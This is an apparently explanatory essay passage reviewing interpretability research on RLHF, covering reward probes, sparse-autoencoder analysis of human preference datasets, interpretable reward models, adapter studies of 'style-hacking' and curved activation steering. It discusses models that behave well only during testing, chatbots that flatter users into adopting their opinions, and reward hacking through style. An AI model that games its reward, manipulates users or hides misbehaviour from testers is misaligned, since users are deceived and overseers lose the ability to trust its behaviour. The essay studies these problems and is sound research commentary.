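In the film-review task, a model that inserts "great" everywhere could receive as much reward as one that expresses approval, which makes the premise plausible. But reward is only one measure of behaviour. Anyone who read a few of the reviews would notice the misplaced words, and a tester could write prompts that the two models would continue differently.

Looking inside a model is more useful when testers can't anticipate when it will misbehave, or when it behaves well only during testing. The authors cite Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) on superficial alignment. It describes how a model could perform well in training because doing so serves some other goal. None of the project's experiments involves such a model. The probes also depend on texts the researchers chose, so they too could miss a problem nobody thought to look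 for. But they might detect differences that replies don't show, since two models could write the same reply with different activations.

Greater capability could also have opposing effects. Marks and colleagues suggest that a larger model might learn the reward more accurately, which they give as one reason Pythia-160m had the best result. If so, mismatches would shrink as models improve, but each remaining mismatch could do more damage. Results from three models with 70 to 160 million parameters can't show which effect would be larger.

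Both risks the paper names could arise without any mismatch between a model and its feedback. Suppose users give a chatbot higher ratings after it has flattered them into adopting its opinions. The feedback then rewards manipulation, and a model that learned it perfectly would manipulate people. For catastrophic outcomes, the paper cites Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), part of which concerns AI systems that get better at reaching goals people can measure, at the expense of things people value but can't measure. Comparing a model with its feedback would not detect either problem.

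### When to trust a warning

The method is least reliable on the models where a check is most needed. *Beyond Training Objectives* acknowledges in an appendix that the probe's training labels assume some agreement between the tuned model and the reward. If a model had diverged so far that it represented rewarded texts as negative, the probe would learn from wrong labels. The researchers tried to avoid this by choosing texts that the reward would clearly favour or penalise, but conceded that the probe might then fail on subtler cases. The limitations section of the NeurIPS paper does not mention this problem.

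A mismatch may also be a false alarm caused by an error in the probe, not the model. To test the probe, researchers could plant an error by tuning a second copy of the model with the score for "precious" reversed, then check whether the probe's estimate for that word falls while its other estimates stay the same. If the estimate for "precious" didn't fall, they would know that the probe can't detect this kind of mismatch.

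A developer would also need to know how large a mismatch calls for intervention. The published results give no guidance because they depend so much on the task. The word-level probes ranked words little better than chance, but the yes-or-no probes were almost always right, so the first result would suggest intervening in every model and the second in none.

Ordinary RLHF also lacks an answer key like the VADER lexicon. A developer can compare a probe's estimate with the reward model's score for the same text. But if the two differ, the developer can't easily tell what accounts for the difference, and if they match, the probe and the reward model may have learned the same mistake. Later researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to other parts of RLHF, including the feedback data and the reward model.

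### What people's choices reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined seven datasets of paired responses, each with a label for the preferred one. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features per dataset and about four active for any one pair. GPT-5 described each feature from five examples. Finally, the researchers estimated how each feature was related to people's choices:

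$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *z* is the strength of the feature in the difference between responses A and B, ℓ is the difference in their lengths, and σ converts any number into a probability. A positive β means that, at equal length, the response with more of the feature tends to win.

One of the datasets is the helpful-and-harmless collection that Marks and colleagues used for DPO. In it, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 14 percentage points, as Anthropic presumably intended, but expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by the same amount. A model tuned on these pairs could learn to avoid admitting doubt, and Movva and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on this dataset makes models overconfident.

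The mismatch with what developers want was larger on LMArena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Refusing a request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points, and the researchers confirmed that the strongest examples were correct refusals of toxic requests. They then trained a small reward model on the LMArena data, and it picked the right response in 8.9% of safety tests, where random guessing would score 25%. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model on the corrected data, it scored 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

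This is good evidence that a faithful model can be unsafe, and that developers can find part of the cause before training. It is weaker evidence that the repair is sufficient, because several reward models trained on other data score above 90% on the same safety tests.

A preference in the data can also be real and still mislead a model. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points, though three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. The labels record which answer people chose but not why, so a model could learn to avoid the subject even when it matters. Annotators also disagreed with one another. Most preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.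 A single score for how well a model matches "human preferences" hides such differences.

A developer who read the whole list of readable features would still miss some of what the data reward. Movva and colleagues measured how well different predictors could identify the response people had chosen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672, while a reward model trained on the full text averaged 0.766. The features also kept only 84% of the original embeddings' improvement over chance. The researchers note that the features are correlated with people's choices but may not have caused them.

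### A reward model with readable weights

A reward model trained on such data usually produces a score with no explanation. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one whose score is a weighted sum of features:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature *i* at the end of the response and $w_i$ is its weight. The VADER reward had almost the same form, with words in place of features. In principle, the weights could replace the lexicon in an experiment like that of Marks and colleagues, though they would describe the reward model and not the people whose feedback trained it.

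The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model. They then discarded the later layers, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and used pairs of preferred and rejected responses to train the earlier layers and the weights. Their largest model, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. A conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size, the score dropped to 68.4, so the features seem to contribute something beyond extra capacity.

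The weights are easy to interpret. A feature for harmful advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight. The positive weight could reveal a shortcut that can't be seen from the total score alone. If the feature responds to the look of a worked calculation, it will raise the score of a wrong answer as well as a right one.

The descriptions deserve more caution than the weights. GPT-4o described one feature as responding to derogatory, offensive or illegal content "with no significant deviations", but one of the feature's three published examples is a mild joke about people of different nationalities ordering in a bar. The training procedure is another reason for caution, because Zhang and colleagues trained the layers below the encoder after training the autoencoder, which may have changed the activations that reach the encoder. Nothing in this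 second stage requires a feature to keep a single meaning.

To test whether a feature works as its description suggests, the researchers multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. The scores of preferred responses to safety questions rose, while the scores of all other responses barely changed. This test is more convincing than a description because it shows how the feature affects the reward, though not what a language model would learn from that reward.

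### What preference training promotes

Clement Neo, one of the authors of the NeurIPS paper, later worked on a study of what preference training does to a language model. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, left the model's own weights unchanged and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, that turns sparse autoencoder features up or down at one layer:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \text{Decoder}(v)$$

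The adapter reads the activations *x* and produces *v*, a list with one entry per feature. A positive entry strengthens the feature, a negative entry weakens it, and zero leaves it unchanged. The model's own weights stay fixed, so *v* contains only what training changed, which the 2024 probes couldn't isolate.

The researchers trained adapters for two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-generated preferences. They used SimPO, a training method similar to DPO that doesn't use the base model as a reference. They then used a language model to sort the features by their descriptions. "Style" covered formatting and punctuation, and "alignment" covered concepts such as honesty, ethics and safety.

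Style features rose from 19% of active features to about 50% in the smaller model, and from 12% to about 42% in the larger one. Alignment features fell from 23% to 13% in the smaller model and from 19% to 9% in the larger. Part of that fall follows from the rise in style features, because the shares must add up to 100%. In the smaller model, the share of features in neither category also fell, from 58% to 38%.

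Switching off parts of the adapter gives better evidence. In the smaller model, removing the adapter's changes to style features raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while removing its changes to alignment features raised it only to 2.63. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the alignment changes. The adapters therefore relied mostly on style to satisfy the preferences, which Ferrao and colleagues call "style-hacking".

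The name implies that style is a poor stand-in for what people want. That may be true of dashes, but the annotators studied by Movva and colleagues often preferred structured answers, even after the researchers controlled for length. A model that learns to format its answers well has learned a real preference from the feedback. Whether that is the wrong thing to learn depends on what the developers hoped the model would learn.

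The results for the larger model also bear on the claim that different models can earn the same reward:

| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Training loss (lower is better) | Mathematics | Truthfulness | Win rate in open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.09 | 75.7% | 61.0% | 34.7% |
| All weights trained | 2.74 | 77.8% | 59.4% | not reported |
| Adapter | 2.46 | 0.0% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
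| Adapter trained without style features | 2.62 | 18.6% | 62.8% | 5.6% |

The adapter did slightly better than full training on the training objective, but it left the model unable to solve school mathematics problems or write coherent answers. This supports the premise that very different models can score similarly on the objective. However, ordinary tests revealed the difference at once, so the example doesn't show that anyone needed to examine the model's internals. Interpretability did help diagnose the problem. When the researchers trained a new adapter that couldn't use style features, the model recovered some of its abilities, though it remained far worse than the original.

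The collapse also limits what the study shows about ordinary RLHF. Full training reached a similar loss while preserving the model's mathematical ability, so it must have changed the model in some other way, perhaps one that relied less on style. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because SimPO has no penalty for drifting from the base model. Marks and colleagues used such a penalty in their PPO experiments.

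### Distances in a curved space

One of Abdullah's more recent papers applies his interest in high-dimensional geometry to interpretability. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose seven authors include Barez and Abdullah, questions whether straight lines describe a model's activations well. The 2024 project had relied on straight lines both in the distances it used as training targets and in the linear probes it trained to predict them.

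The paper is about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it generates text. The usual method subtracts the average activations for unwanted behaviour from the average for wanted behaviour, then shifts the model's activations in the resulting direction. This can fail if the activations lie on a curved surface, because shifting them in a straight line may take them off the surface into a region the model doesn't normally use.

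To look for curvature, the researchers trained networks to compress activations into a few numbers and rebuild them. They used these networks to estimate the shortest path between two points along the surface, called the geodesic, and compared it with the straight-line distance:

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{geodesic}}}{d_{\text{straight}}}$$

On a flat surface with no stretching, *R* is 1. For two points on opposite sides of a circle, it is about 1.57. The researchers sampled 500 pairs of activations for each of four concepts, including power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. Many values of *R* were well above 1, and they varied between concepts.

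A high ratio doesn't always mean curvature. The researchers define the ratio with the geodesic measured in the units of the activation space, but the straight line measured between the compressed versions of the points. If rebuilding the activations doubled every distance, the ratio would be 2 even on a flat surface. The steering results are therefore better evidence that the shape matters.

Raval and colleagues used polynomial kernel principal component analysis to map activations into a space where a straight step corresponds to a curved path through the original space. They took the step there, mapped the result back, and restored the part of the activation that the mapping had left out. On artificial data with a known shape, the curved method had its clearest advantage when curvature was high, straying about a third as far from the surface as straight steering did. It also outperformed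 straight steering across several behaviours in two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini.

If these findings extend to the models of 2024, they give another reason to doubt the sizes of the activation deltas. Suppose "great" and the neutral word "okay" lie on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1, while "good" and "okay" lie 2.5 apart on a flat stretch. In a straight line, "great" is 2 from "okay", so it looks closer to neutral than "good" does. Along the surface, it is 3.14 away, which is farther than "good". Uneven curvature could therefore have put the training targets in the wrong order, even if the model had ranked the words correctly. The signs would not have changed, because they came from the dataset's labels. Recomputing the 2024 deltas with distances along the surface would show whether curvature contributed to the poor rankings.
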